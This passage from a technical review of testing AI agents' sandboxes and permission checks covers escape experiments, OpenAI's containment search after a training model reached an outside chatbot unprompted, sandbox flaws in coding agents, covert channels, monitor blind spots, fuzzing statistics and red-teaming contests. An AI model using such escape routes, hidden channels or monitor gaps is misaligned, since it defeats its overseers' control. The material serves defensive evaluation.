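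Rebuilding the software made the agent's job harder. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches and combined four flaws to escape. Dinaburg gave it little help beyond restarting the host when the host froze. One of the flaws was in Debian's kernel, which he had not rebuilt, so a newer kernel would have broken this chain, though the agent might well have found a replacement. The flaw in the virtual-machine software had no patch when he published, although its developers had a report of it.

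The test involved only one model attacking one computer. Dinaburg had turned off some of the host's protections against processor flaws, and the agent noticed this and tried to exploit it, but failed. He also ran the agent on the host and let it connect into the virtual machine, so that a crash inside the virtual machine wouldn't end the test. The agent could have cheated from the host, and he planned to check for this by auditing the final exploit. It may also have learned things about the host that an agent confined to the virtual machine would have had to work out.

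### OpenAI's search of its own containment

OpenAI ran a much larger search this autumn, after another failure of its own. On September 20, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that turns site names into network addresses. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), monitors detected the connection within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after it began. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack the environments that contain those models.

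OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the search. The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and pass messages between environments that should have been isolated. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In some tests they had source code and technical documents.

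| Goal | What the agents found |
|---|---|
| Cross security boundaries | Combinations of flaws that let them leave lightweight virtual machines and run code on the host |
| Reach the internet | Flaws in almost every service that still offered limited access, including those for logging, metrics and logins |
| Pass messages | Hidden channels through shared processors, storage and certificate records, most of them slow |

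They also found a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library widely used in internet software. Brotli handles data that crosses the sandbox boundary, though few people would list a compression library as part of a sandbox. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that patches are out for Brotli and for several programs and programming languages that rely on it.

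Some tests started partway through an attack. In one, the agents started from the assumption that an intruder already controlled a host machine, and the test measured how much further they could get. This lets testers check an inner layer without first breaking the outer one, but a finding from such a test isn't a complete route out of the sandbox.

OpenAI stresses that it told these agents to look for weaknesses. The results therefore show that the routes existed, but give little evidence of how often a model would look for one unprompted. The September model, however, found a gap without such an instruction.

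OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. It patched software, tightened network restrictions and added monitoring. It also worked with the maintainers of gVisor, Kata Containers and Docker's open-source core to fix flaws in those projects. Training resumed on October 1. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming, which will also test the systems that detect and stop a run. Given the delay in September, these systems need testing as much as the virtual machines do.

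### Checking the configuration

Configuration faults take much less effort to find. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) lists several that let code communicate even though the virtual machine works as designed. One is a DNS service that remains available in an otherwise disconnected environment, similar to the gap the September model found. Another is an empty list of permitted sites that the software interprets as allowing every site. An evaluator can use a short script, without a model, to check the property that no connection succeeds when the list is empty.

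Sandbox tests also need to cover who can change the sandbox's settings. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes a flaw in DeepSeek's harness that let an attacker's text make an agent turn off its own file sandbox without the user's approval. DeepSeek has fixed the flaw. A test that checked only whether the sandbox blocked forbidden writes would have missed it, because the sandbox did block them until the agent turned it off.

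A sandbox can leak credentials even when its other protections work. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could let an add-on kit the developer had approved once send the developer's real API keys to an attacker. Version 0.55.0 fixes the flaw.

An evaluator can compare protections by keeping the agent the same and changing only the protections around it. Red Hat (2026) set up three copies of one coding agent, with the same model and container image, under different protections. It argues that users need both its virtual-machine layer, which isolates kernel exploits but doesn't filter network traffic, and a tool called OpenShell, which catches data leaks but can't stop a kernel exploit. An evaluator who tried only kernel exploits would rate the virtual-machine layer well and miss that it leaves network traffic unfiltered.

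### Programs that trust the agent's files

In July the firm Pillar Security published seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, just by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

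| Product | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The sandbox profile allowed everything it didn't specifically forbid | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Same as above |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed, with a public advisory |
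| Cursor | An extension ran a Python program that the agent had altered | Fixed, with a public advisory |
| Cursor | An extension obeyed Git settings that the sandbox's path rules had missed | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks in the project folder ran outside the sandbox | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A rule approved a Git command by its name and ignored its arguments | Patched in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |

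The task file, the Python program, the Git settings and the hooks all involve a trusted program acting on the agent's files. The permissive profile is a configuration fault, and the Git command is a failure of permission rules like those behind the dispute over Claude Code. Docker's service is also a trusted program, but it takes requests directly from the agent.

Suppose the agent in the running example adds a settings file to the project folder. The policy permits the write, and the file's resolved path lies inside the folder, so the evaluator's check passes. After the agent finishes its task, the user opens the project in an editor. An extension reads the new file and starts a program with the user's full access. That program can delete files or use the network.

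A monitor on the sandboxed process records only one permitted write. Following every process that the agent starts doesn't catch the harmful one, because the editor started it. The folder check stated earlier misses it for the same reason. The test environment can also hide the problem. If it has no editor installed, or the evaluator deletes the environment as soon as the agent stops, nothing ever reads the file.

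Cohen and colleagues instead recommend recording which files the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read them, and whether something then ran. They report that every escape in the series follows this sequence of write, read and execution, so the monitor doesn't need a list of dangerous files beforehand. Pillar sells a product that does this, so it has an interest in the argument, but Cursor's and OpenAI's patches are good evidence that the faults were real.

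Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity reports because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. The lower rating may be fair, but it doesn't change whether the agent breached the boundary. These conditions may be easier to meet than Google implied, because coding agents routinely read unfamiliar documentation, bug reports and code.

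### Approved servers that pass data on

A network filter can have the same blind spot. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't reach it. Tuttle explains that the firewall reads the site name at the start of each encrypted connection and checks it against the user's list. It doesn't decrypt ordinary permitted connections.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw that the security start-up AIR announced in October. It lets an agent get around a sandbox's limits on which servers it can contact. The agent could use the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass information to it. The sandbox never connected to the unapproved server, and AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that from the sandbox's side "everything looked fine". AIR had found no sign that anyone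 had used the flaw, but it couldn't rule that out.

According to Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. It already acknowledges a related limit in its documentation: a list of permitted domains controls which site name a connection uses, but not which application behind that name answers. Tuttle had written in August that code escapes containment if it can use a trusted service as a relay, even if the virtual machine is not breached. AIR's finding therefore counts as an escape by Vercel's own standard.

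A log of the sandbox's connections would show only approved destinations. To detect this kind of breach, the evaluator needs a record of what a forbidden server received. Zhu and colleagues use such records as one source of evidence in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. The problem doesn't arise in the running example because the agent has no network access, and so no approved server to misuse.

### A benchmark for escapes

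UK AISI has released SandboxEscapeBench, an open-source benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, and the evaluator can record the escape without exposing a real system.

The arrangement works only if the outer machine can contain an agent that has just escaped the inner one. The Trail of Bits test gives evaluators of models with strong hacking skills reason to check whether it can.

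A score on the benchmark measures how well a model can escape containers, which can help an evaluator decide how much isolation the model needs. It doesn't show whether a particular product's sandbox is sound. Container escapes are also a different problem from editors that run an agent's files.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sets out to assess other people's arguments on the question. In the events he starts from, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and even a careful operator might not have stopped them. But Green notes that OpenAI rebuilt the affected service without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Because OpenAI ran the sandbox so carelessly, these events can't show whether a well-run one would have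 contained the agents.

Bhardwaj argues for microVMs and Vercel argues for network controls. Both assume that better isolation is worth building, and some evidence supports them. In the Trail of Bits test, rebuilding the virtual-machine software made escape harder. Defenders also have access to the same models as attackers, and OpenAI's kernel search produced patches as well as exploits.

In his second round, however, Dinaburg found that a patch only helps once it is installed. He concludes that nobody can assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent, and that operators should treat such agents like skilled, persistent human intruders.

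Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident. They think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A sandbox doesn't make a model less inclined to look for a way out, and a model that keeps looking needs to find only one gap. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* goes further, calling attempts at control futile and urging policymakers to turn to defence. That policy advice doesn't imply that an individual evaluator should stop isolating agents. Even an imperfect sandbox stops many attempts and gives monitors more time to notice the rest.

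OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone either. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists sandboxing alongside alignment, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. Isolation on this scale is also expensive. In August OpenAI said that meeting its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

There is fairly strong evidence that a sandbox alone is not enough for a model that can spend hours looking for flaws and has been given, or has found, a reason to. The evidence is much weaker for the agent in the running example, which has an ordinary task and no network access. That agent is probably more likely to escape through the user's editor than through an unknown flaw in a virtual machine. Better isolation won't prevent this, because the user has to open the agent's files to benefit from its work.

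## How long to search and what a clean result shows

None of the searches described so far ends by itself. A fuzzer can keep generating inputs until someone stops it, and one that has found no breach might find one a minute later. The evaluator has to decide when to stop and what a clean result shows, and both judgments depend partly on what the evaluator has been counting.

### Four ways to measure coverage

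| What the evaluator counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Code edges, the jumps from one block of code to the next | Whether the code acted on a permitted file or a forbidden one |
| Sequences of tool calls | The effects of each call, and often its arguments |
| Policy rules that some test has exercised | Rules that nobody wrote |
| Deliberately broken policies that the tests catch | Mistakes already in the original policy, and breaches outside the policy checker |

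Code coverage is the usual measure in ordinary fuzzing. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers in *SoK* and found that 77% used it in some form. Fuzzers that reach more code tend to find more bugs, but coverage is easy to mismeasure. In one paper's set-up, a new fuzzer appeared to reach 8.44% more edges than its rival. When Schloegel and colleagues measured both on a neutral copy of the program, the lead shrank to 1.69%.

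ToFu's edge counts also depend on the server's language. For Python servers, ToFu includes edges in the libraries loaded with the tool. For JavaScript servers, it counts only edges in the server's own files and stops at 1,024 per tool. Ananto and colleagues therefore never compare coverage between tools or languages.

A more basic weakness of code coverage is that it can't reveal a missing permission check, because it measures only code that exists. If a file tool never checks whether a path is inside the permitted folder, a few ordinary calls may still run every line and give 100% coverage.

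Tool-call sequences, which guide VeriGrey's search, reflect an agent's behavior more closely, but they have no fixed total because an agent can always make one more call. An evaluator can therefore report that new sequences have become rare, but not what percentage of possible sequences the tests have covered.

A policy has a fixed number of rules, so it is possible to measure how many of them the tests cover. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write access policies for 228 software projects and other models to write tests for those policies. They measured coverage in three policy languages. In Cedar, a rule counts as covered once a test evaluates it. In OpenFGA, where access depends on relations such as owning a document, they also used a stricter measure, which counts a relation as covered only if it allows a request in one test and denies a request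 in another. This measure suits a permission boundary better, because tests in which a rule only allows requests can't show that it ever denies one. The tests met the stricter measure for 49% to 77% of relations, depending on the models.

Mostofa and colleagues' results also show why a pass rate should be reported with a coverage figure. For one monitoring platform, a generated policy passed 57 of 58 tests, but the tests exercised only 9 of its 14 relations. Combining tests from two models usually increased coverage. For OpenFGA policies written by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4's tests covered 67.6% of relations and GLM-5.2's covered 51.3%, while the two sets together covered 75.0%.

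### Breaking the policy on purpose

Even full rule coverage shows only that the tests reached every rule, not that they would fail if a rule were wrong. Mutation testing checks directly whether they would. The evaluator makes many copies of the policy, puts one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the share of copies that make at least one test fail. Evan Martin and Tao Xie applied the method to access-control policies in 2007.

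The running example's short policy allows the file-editing tool, allows the shell tool if the program is Git, and denies everything else. Three tests could exercise both rules and the default with an edit and a Git command that the checker should allow, and a web fetch that it should deny. Rule coverage would then be complete.

| Fault put into the policy | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Remove the rule that allows editing | The edit |
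| Remove the rule that allows Git | The Git command |
| Change the default from deny to allow | The web fetch |
| Let the Git rule allow every shell command | None |

The tests catch three of the four faults. The fault they miss is the most dangerous for this policy because it lets the agent run an ordinary deletion command. A fourth test that sends such a command and checks that it is denied would catch it.

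Some faults don't change any decision, such as swapping two rules that never match the same call. No test can catch these, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. Mutation testing also treats the original policy as correct, so a perfect score wouldn't reveal that the original policy in the running example already allows a Git command that deletes files.

Published mutation scores for agents' permission policies seem rare, although *PBT-Bench* graded tests of ordinary Python libraries in a similar way. Mutation scoring takes little compute for a permission checker, because the checker needs no model and can run thousands of tests quickly.

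### One minute per tool, or one day

ToFu gives the best published evidence on how long to fuzz an agent's tools. Ananto and colleagues fuzzed every tool they could reach for 60 seconds, and gave 34 of the 273 servers a further 24-hour run each. Of the 253 bugs they confirmed, 231 appeared within 60 seconds. The other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes.

That means 91% of the bugs appeared in the first minute, but this figure is biased upward because the other 239 servers had no long runs that could have found later bugs. In the long runs, 80% of the reproducible bugs first appeared within a minute. If the other servers are similar, longer runs would have found more bugs in them too.

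An evaluator could instead stop when coverage levels off. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. In ToFu's long runs, 56% of tools reached their final coverage within the first minute, and 73% reached at least nine tenths of it. But coverage of one tool, which compares football players, rose from 187 edges at one minute to 495 by the end. A flat coverage curve is also a risky reason to stop looking for breaches, since a forbidden path can run code that the fuzzer has already covered.

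Time still mattered less than getting the tools to work. In each of three repeat runs, ToFu executed only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools on its list, often because logins were missing or servers wouldn't start. The remaining tools added nothing to the bug count, however long the run. An evaluator with a spare day would probably find more bugs by setting up test accounts than by extending the runs.

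Other tools' results give some idea of what a clean result from ToFu means. ToFu found no confirmed bugs in 155 servers, but at least one of five other analysers flagged 88 of them. Many of these flags are weak evidence that ToFu missed a bug, because they come from scans of source code or descriptions and often concern problems ToFu doesn't test for. VIPER-MCP is a stricter comparison because it confirms exploits by running an agent. It confirmed exploits in 11 servers. ToFu had reported bugs in seven of them, and the exploits in the other four used tools whose purpose is to run code or commands. So ToFu may miss little of what VIPER-MCP can confirm on working servers, though 11 servers is a small sample.

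### Stable totals, changing bugs

Ananto and colleagues also ran the full version of ToFu three times with the same settings. The runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, totals within about 2% of each other, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three runs.

Any two runs had 75% to 81% of their combined candidates in common, so each found roughly 50 that the other missed. Nobody had checked these candidates by hand, so some were false alarms, but the same randomness would affect which real bugs a run finds.

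The three runs also reused one saved set of the language model's answers, so only the fuzzer's choices differed. Runs with new answers would probably vary more.

A total from one run is therefore good enough for comparing two versions of a fuzzer, but a clean result for one particular tool is not very reliable. An evaluator interested in that tool should run the search several times and combine the findings. If a bug disappears from the next run after a repair, the developers may have fixed it, or the fuzzer may have missed it. They can find out by replaying the saved input that caused the bug.

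### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 300 tasks and sees no breach. The breach rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough that no breach happened to occur in 300 tasks. A short calculation gives the highest breach rate that is still plausible after this result.

Let p be the chance of a breach in one run, and assume that p stays the same and the runs are independent. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, find the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

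(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an agent commits no breaches in n independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach rate is about 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the agent then handles 10,000 tasks a day, the result is compatible with as many as 100 breaches a day. The evaluator would need 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one breach a day.

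In *HALLPERM*, none of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models used a risky hidden argument, but each model faced only 40 requests that called for one. By the rule above, a model's true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The upper limit is probably higher than that, because many of the requests were rewordings of each other.

The assumption that tests are independent is often the weakest one. Sending the same call to a permission checker 300 times amounts to one test, because the checker should give the same answer every time. In AISI's incident, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online, so one run affected later ones.

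The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks that the evaluator tested. Testing an agent with 300 requests to correct spelling mistakes provides little evidence about how it will behave when its main task is reading e-mail from strangers.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every breach. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). With an oracle that detects half, the breach rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 clean runs. If a file monitor doesn't record what the user's editor does later, s is zero for breaches that happen through the editor, and no number of clean runs would put a bound on their rate.

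### The chance that the next input shows something new

The rule of three uses only the fact that no breach occurred. The Good–Turing estimate also uses what the clean runs did. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It estimates the chance of meeting something that has never turned up before:

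chance that the next run is new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of runs so far, and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the agent in the running example has done 1,000 tasks, and 20 of its tool-call sequences appeared exactly once. The estimate is 20/1,000, so about 2% of further tasks should produce a new sequence.

This works because the sequence in any one of the 1,000 runs would be new compared with the other 999 only if it appeared exactly once. That is true of 20 of the 1,000 runs.

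Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought into fuzzing an estimate of the chance that the next input will show something new. It treats a fuzzer like an ecologist sampling species in a forest. In one example, the estimate was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can set a threshold in advance and stop when the estimate falls below it.

The argument for using this estimate to judge safety is that an input that triggers an undiscovered bug also shows something new, so the chance of seeing something new should be at least as high as the chance of triggering a new bug. For permission breaches, whether this holds depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as new. A tool may run exactly the same code when it opens a forbidden file as when it opens a permitted one. If the evaluator counts only code edges, the breach adds nothing, and the estimate can approach zero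 while the breach remains easy to trigger. Counting the resolved folders that the tool opened would avoid the problem in this case.

The estimate can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, because one run can cover many new blocks of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first run covers 23 blocks. All 23 have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 23/1. The 100th run takes a long, rare path and raises the number of blocks seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21.

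Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. After 100 runs that number is 3, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their version had a median error about a fifth as large as the original's. A tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time.

### Guided search and adaptive attackers

Both calculations assume that every run draws from the same distribution. Greybox fuzzing changes the distribution by design, because each time the fuzzer keeps a promising input and makes variants of it, it becomes more likely to reach nearby behaviour. A bug that was almost unreachable in the first hour may be easy to reach in the fifth, and statistics from the first hour won't reflect that.

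Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that risk estimates designed for unguided fuzzing are far too low when the search is guided. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk she thought she had reached.

Existing corrections are rough. One uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last kept a new input. In Lee and Böhme's tests, its estimates were at least 100 times too low for every program. Another averages separate estimates for each seed, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. Even with Lee and Böhme's improvement, its estimates were about 30 times too high on average. Overestimating wastes time but is safer than underestimating. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that the same bias prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could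 ever reach.

VeriGrey's search is also guided, so it has the same problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether the corrected estimates work for tool-call sequences. Each VeriGrey search also had only about 11 runs per injection task. Even if those runs were independent, 11 clean ones would not rule out a success rate of about 24%.

Attackers are a worse problem than guided search because they don't draw inputs at random. If one text in a million gets past the boundary, an agent may never meet it by accident, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing guarantee to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. That is a strong assumption, since an attacker may have a newer model. VeriGrey's results showed that a defence that looks strong against a simple search can fail against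 a better one.

To test for accidental breaches, an evaluator can run tasks from real use without guided search and report the rule-of-three bound. No such percentage is justified for attacks, so it is more honest to describe the search that failed, including its starting texts, its budget, the model that wrote the variants and whether the search adapted to the defence. Readers can then judge whether a likely attacker would try harder.

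### How researchers are supposed to report fuzzing

Fuzzing depends on chance, so researchers have published standards for fuzzing experiments. Schloegel and colleagues summarise two earlier sets, from 2018 and 2022, and add their own. They recommend at least ten runs of each experiment, usually of at least 24 hours. They also recommend that researchers disclose their seeds, compare the new fuzzer with current rivals and with the program it builds on, use a statistical test, and report how much the results varied.

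With only three runs of each fuzzer instead of ten, the usual test can never show a significant difference at the usual 5% cut-off. The clearest possible result is that all three runs of one fuzzer beat all three runs of the other. Two equally good fuzzers would still produce a result that clear 10% of the time, because it occurs in 2 of the 20 ways their runs can be ranked.

| Standard | ToFu | VeriGrey's main experiment |
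|---|---|---|
| At least ten runs | Three of the complete version, one of everything else | One search for each task, method and model |
| At least 24 hours | 60 seconds per tool, plus 24 hours for 34 servers | Up to 100 agent runs per search |
| Disclosed seeds | Explains how it makes them, and tests a version with none | One standard template, printed in the paper |
| Suitable baselines | Five other analysers, but not Atheris, on which it builds | A fuzzer that the researchers built themselves |
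| Statistical test | None, but gives the spread of three runs | None |

Neither study meets the standards for repeats, but this weakens some conclusions more than others. Zhang and colleagues ran 582 searches, and VeriGrey's 33-point lead with GPT-4.1 is an average over 97 tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap of about 6 points between the baseline and the version of VeriGrey with more ordinary variants could more easily be due to chance. Removing the model's choice of checks reduced ToFu's candidates by 28%, far more than the 2% variation between repeat runs.

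ToolFuzz's results as a baseline for ToFu don't show what ToolFuzz could do under better conditions. Ananto and colleagues ran it with a smaller model than ToFu used, to limit the cost. It also lost its ability to track how a tool's code processes arguments, because MCP servers run as separate processes.

Some of the standards don't transfer well to agents. Ten 24-hour runs on each of ToFu's 273 servers would take one machine about seven and a half years, testing one server at a time. Repeating VeriGrey's 582 searches ten times could take more than half a million agent runs, each with several calls to a paid model. Repeating a random sample of the searches and reporting how much the results vary would be a cheaper compromise. Testers can still disclose their seeds, which takes almost no extra work.

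Ordinary fuzzing research often falls short as well. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, 63% used no statistical test and half didn't disclose their exact seeds. The reviewers then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and couldn't fully confirm the claims. One paper had reported that its fuzzer covered 33% more code than a rival on a browser's JavaScript engine, but in the repeat it covered 2% less.

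They also checked 339 CVE identifiers that fuzzing papers had listed as evidence of real vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored another 20%. A further 11% were invalid, and most of the rest were not yet public. CVE numbers are therefore weaker evidence for agent studies such as AgentFuzz, which lists 23. A fix by the tool's developers is better evidence that a reported flaw was real.

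## Automated search compared with manual red-teaming

Manual testers of coding agents often start where ToFu does, with the list of tools and the arguments they accept. Plaskett calls this a natural place to begin because any argument could be an entry point for an attack. He relies on the harness's code to determine which tools exist, since a model asked about its own tools sometimes names ones it doesn't have. He also reviews the code that decides which commands are safe, the settings files that control the agent, and the ways an attacker's text can reach the agent.

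Experience helps a tester decide where to look. Plaskett found that a flaw in one coding agent often turned up in another, because the products make similar design choices. A tester who has read one vendor's security notices can try the same idea on another product. A fuzzer does this only if someone puts the idea into its seeds or grammar.

Model refusals slow down manual testing. Models often refused Plaskett's requests when they looked like malware, so he had to make an action look harmless before he could see how the harness would handle it. An evaluator who sends calls directly to the harness avoids that work.

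### A contest with 464 participants

In a red-teaming contest, many people attack the same targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, which the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or about one in 31.

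Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of content the agent would read, such as an e-mail, a file or part of a web page. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

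In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if it passed two checks. A program looked for the harmful tool call, and a model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it from the user. The second check lowered the success rates substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%, but took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%, and probably took the action in about 2%. The rates of harmful action are the relevant ones for permission testing, because a forbidden action is a breach whether or not the agent discloses it.

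Attackers can also eventually succeed in many scenarios even when their success rate per attempt is low. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so the participants don't seem to have been running out of attacks. But many of those attacks were near copies of one another. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant wrote every version the researchers identified. A contest's result may therefore depend more on whether a few very good attackers take part than on how many people do.

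The organisers judged each submitted attack once, and some attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. They also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models, and many of the tools were simulated. The contest therefore measured how often people could get a model to attempt a harmful action with no permission layer to block it. It did not include an automated attacker for comparison.

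### People and automated search on the same targets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared automated attacks with manual red-teaming in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, some with automated methods and some through a contest with more than 500 participants. One automated method was a search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attack texts. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, the participants collectively in 100%, and a fixed set of attacks in none.

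The participants' success rate is collective, so a case counted if any one of them managed it. A fairer comparison for 500 people would be many searches with different seeds and models. Nasr and colleagues also wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that took, so the two percentages don't show which approach needed less effort. However, the participants succeeded even where they had little information about the system and little feedback from it.

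A search's success depends heavily on its design. One defence repeats the user's request after each tool call, and VeriGrey got past it far more often than its simple baseline did. Nasr and colleagues' search got past the same kind of defence more than 95% of the time, and their human participants produced 178 successful attacks on it. The models and budgets differed, but an evaluator who had run only the weakest of these searches would have concluded that people were far better than machines. Current models would probably narrow the gap between automated search and people, since the ones that wrote the search's texts in 2025 are now old.

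Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the opposite. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with 30 challenges in attacking language models, over 400 days. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Full automation succeeded more often (76.9%) than a mix of automated and manual work (63.1%).

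| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved | 47.6% | 69.5% (including mixed approaches) |
| Average attempts per session | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Median time to a solution | 1.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

Much of the 22-point gap could come from persistence. Users chose their own method, and someone who writes a script for a puzzle is probably more committed, and perhaps more skilled, than someone who types three guesses and leaves. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation. Their first rules labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up quickly counted as a manual failure.

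The times are weak evidence too. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve in two minutes, so the easy challenges make manual work look fast. They also give a median of 22 minutes for all successful users, which is longer than either median in the table and so must measure something else.

In one Crucible challenge, which resembles a test of a permission boundary, a chatbot could query a database but had to keep one table secret. Only 26 people tried it, and 85% of them used automation. About half of those succeeded, while the paper's table shows no success among the about four people who didn't use automation. One script succeeded on its 614th request, long after most people would have stopped. Four people are far too few for a comparison, but the case suggests that automation helps when each request takes little effort and the useful variation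 is hard to guess.

None of these three studies isolates permission breaches. Most of Crucible's challenges involve a chatbot and a secret, and in the other two studies the attackers had to influence a model that already had the tools it needed. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how people and automated search compare at persuading models than of how they compare at finding flaws in a permission checker. No published study seems to give people and a fuzzer the same harness, policy and budget.

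### Flaws in real coding agents

The best record of what people find in the checkers themselves is Plaskett's list of 29 flaws, in six classes, that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had fixed by May 2026. The list doesn't explain how each finder worked, so some may have used automated tools. The last column is a judgement about whether the published methods described so far could have found flaws of each class.

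| Class of flaw | Entries | Nearest published method | Could it have found them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command avoids an approval prompt | 10 | *ParseGap*'s generated shell commands | Probably most |
| An agent escapes its sandbox | 6 | Pillar's tracing of files that trusted programs read | It could detect some, but doesn't generate them |
| An agent overwrites protected settings | 5 | ToFu's path check | It could generate some, but wouldn't report them |
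| Code runs before the user trusts the folder | 4 | None | No |
| An agent contacts an untrusted host | 2 | ToFu's check on network addresses; property checks on lists of permitted sites | Perhaps |
| A link opened in a browser misuses the agent | 2 | None | No |

Approval prompts are the largest class, with nine entries for Claude Code and one for Codex. In most of them, the checker classified a command as harmless even though the command could write a file or start another program. Plaskett explains that the code for recognising safe commands is complex and can interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it. *ParseGap* looks for this disagreement, but it would need a grammar that includes the right options. The Codex entry involved PowerShell, a Windows shell, so a grammar for Unix shells would never produce that command.

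Several of the sandbox escapes take two steps. In one pattern, the agent creates a link inside the project that points elsewhere, and a program outside the sandbox later writes through that link. ToFu tests one call at a time, so it wouldn't set up the first step. Pillar's tracing could detect when an outside program acts on a settings file or a Git hook, but a person or a generator would first have to make the agent write that file.

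The protected-settings flaws are all in Cursor, and at least two depend on how Windows reads file paths. ToFu generates disguised paths, but its main evaluation ran on Linux, and the property it checks is that the file lies inside the permitted folder. A project's settings file is inside that folder, so ToFu could overwrite it and report nothing unless the evaluator added a property about protected files.

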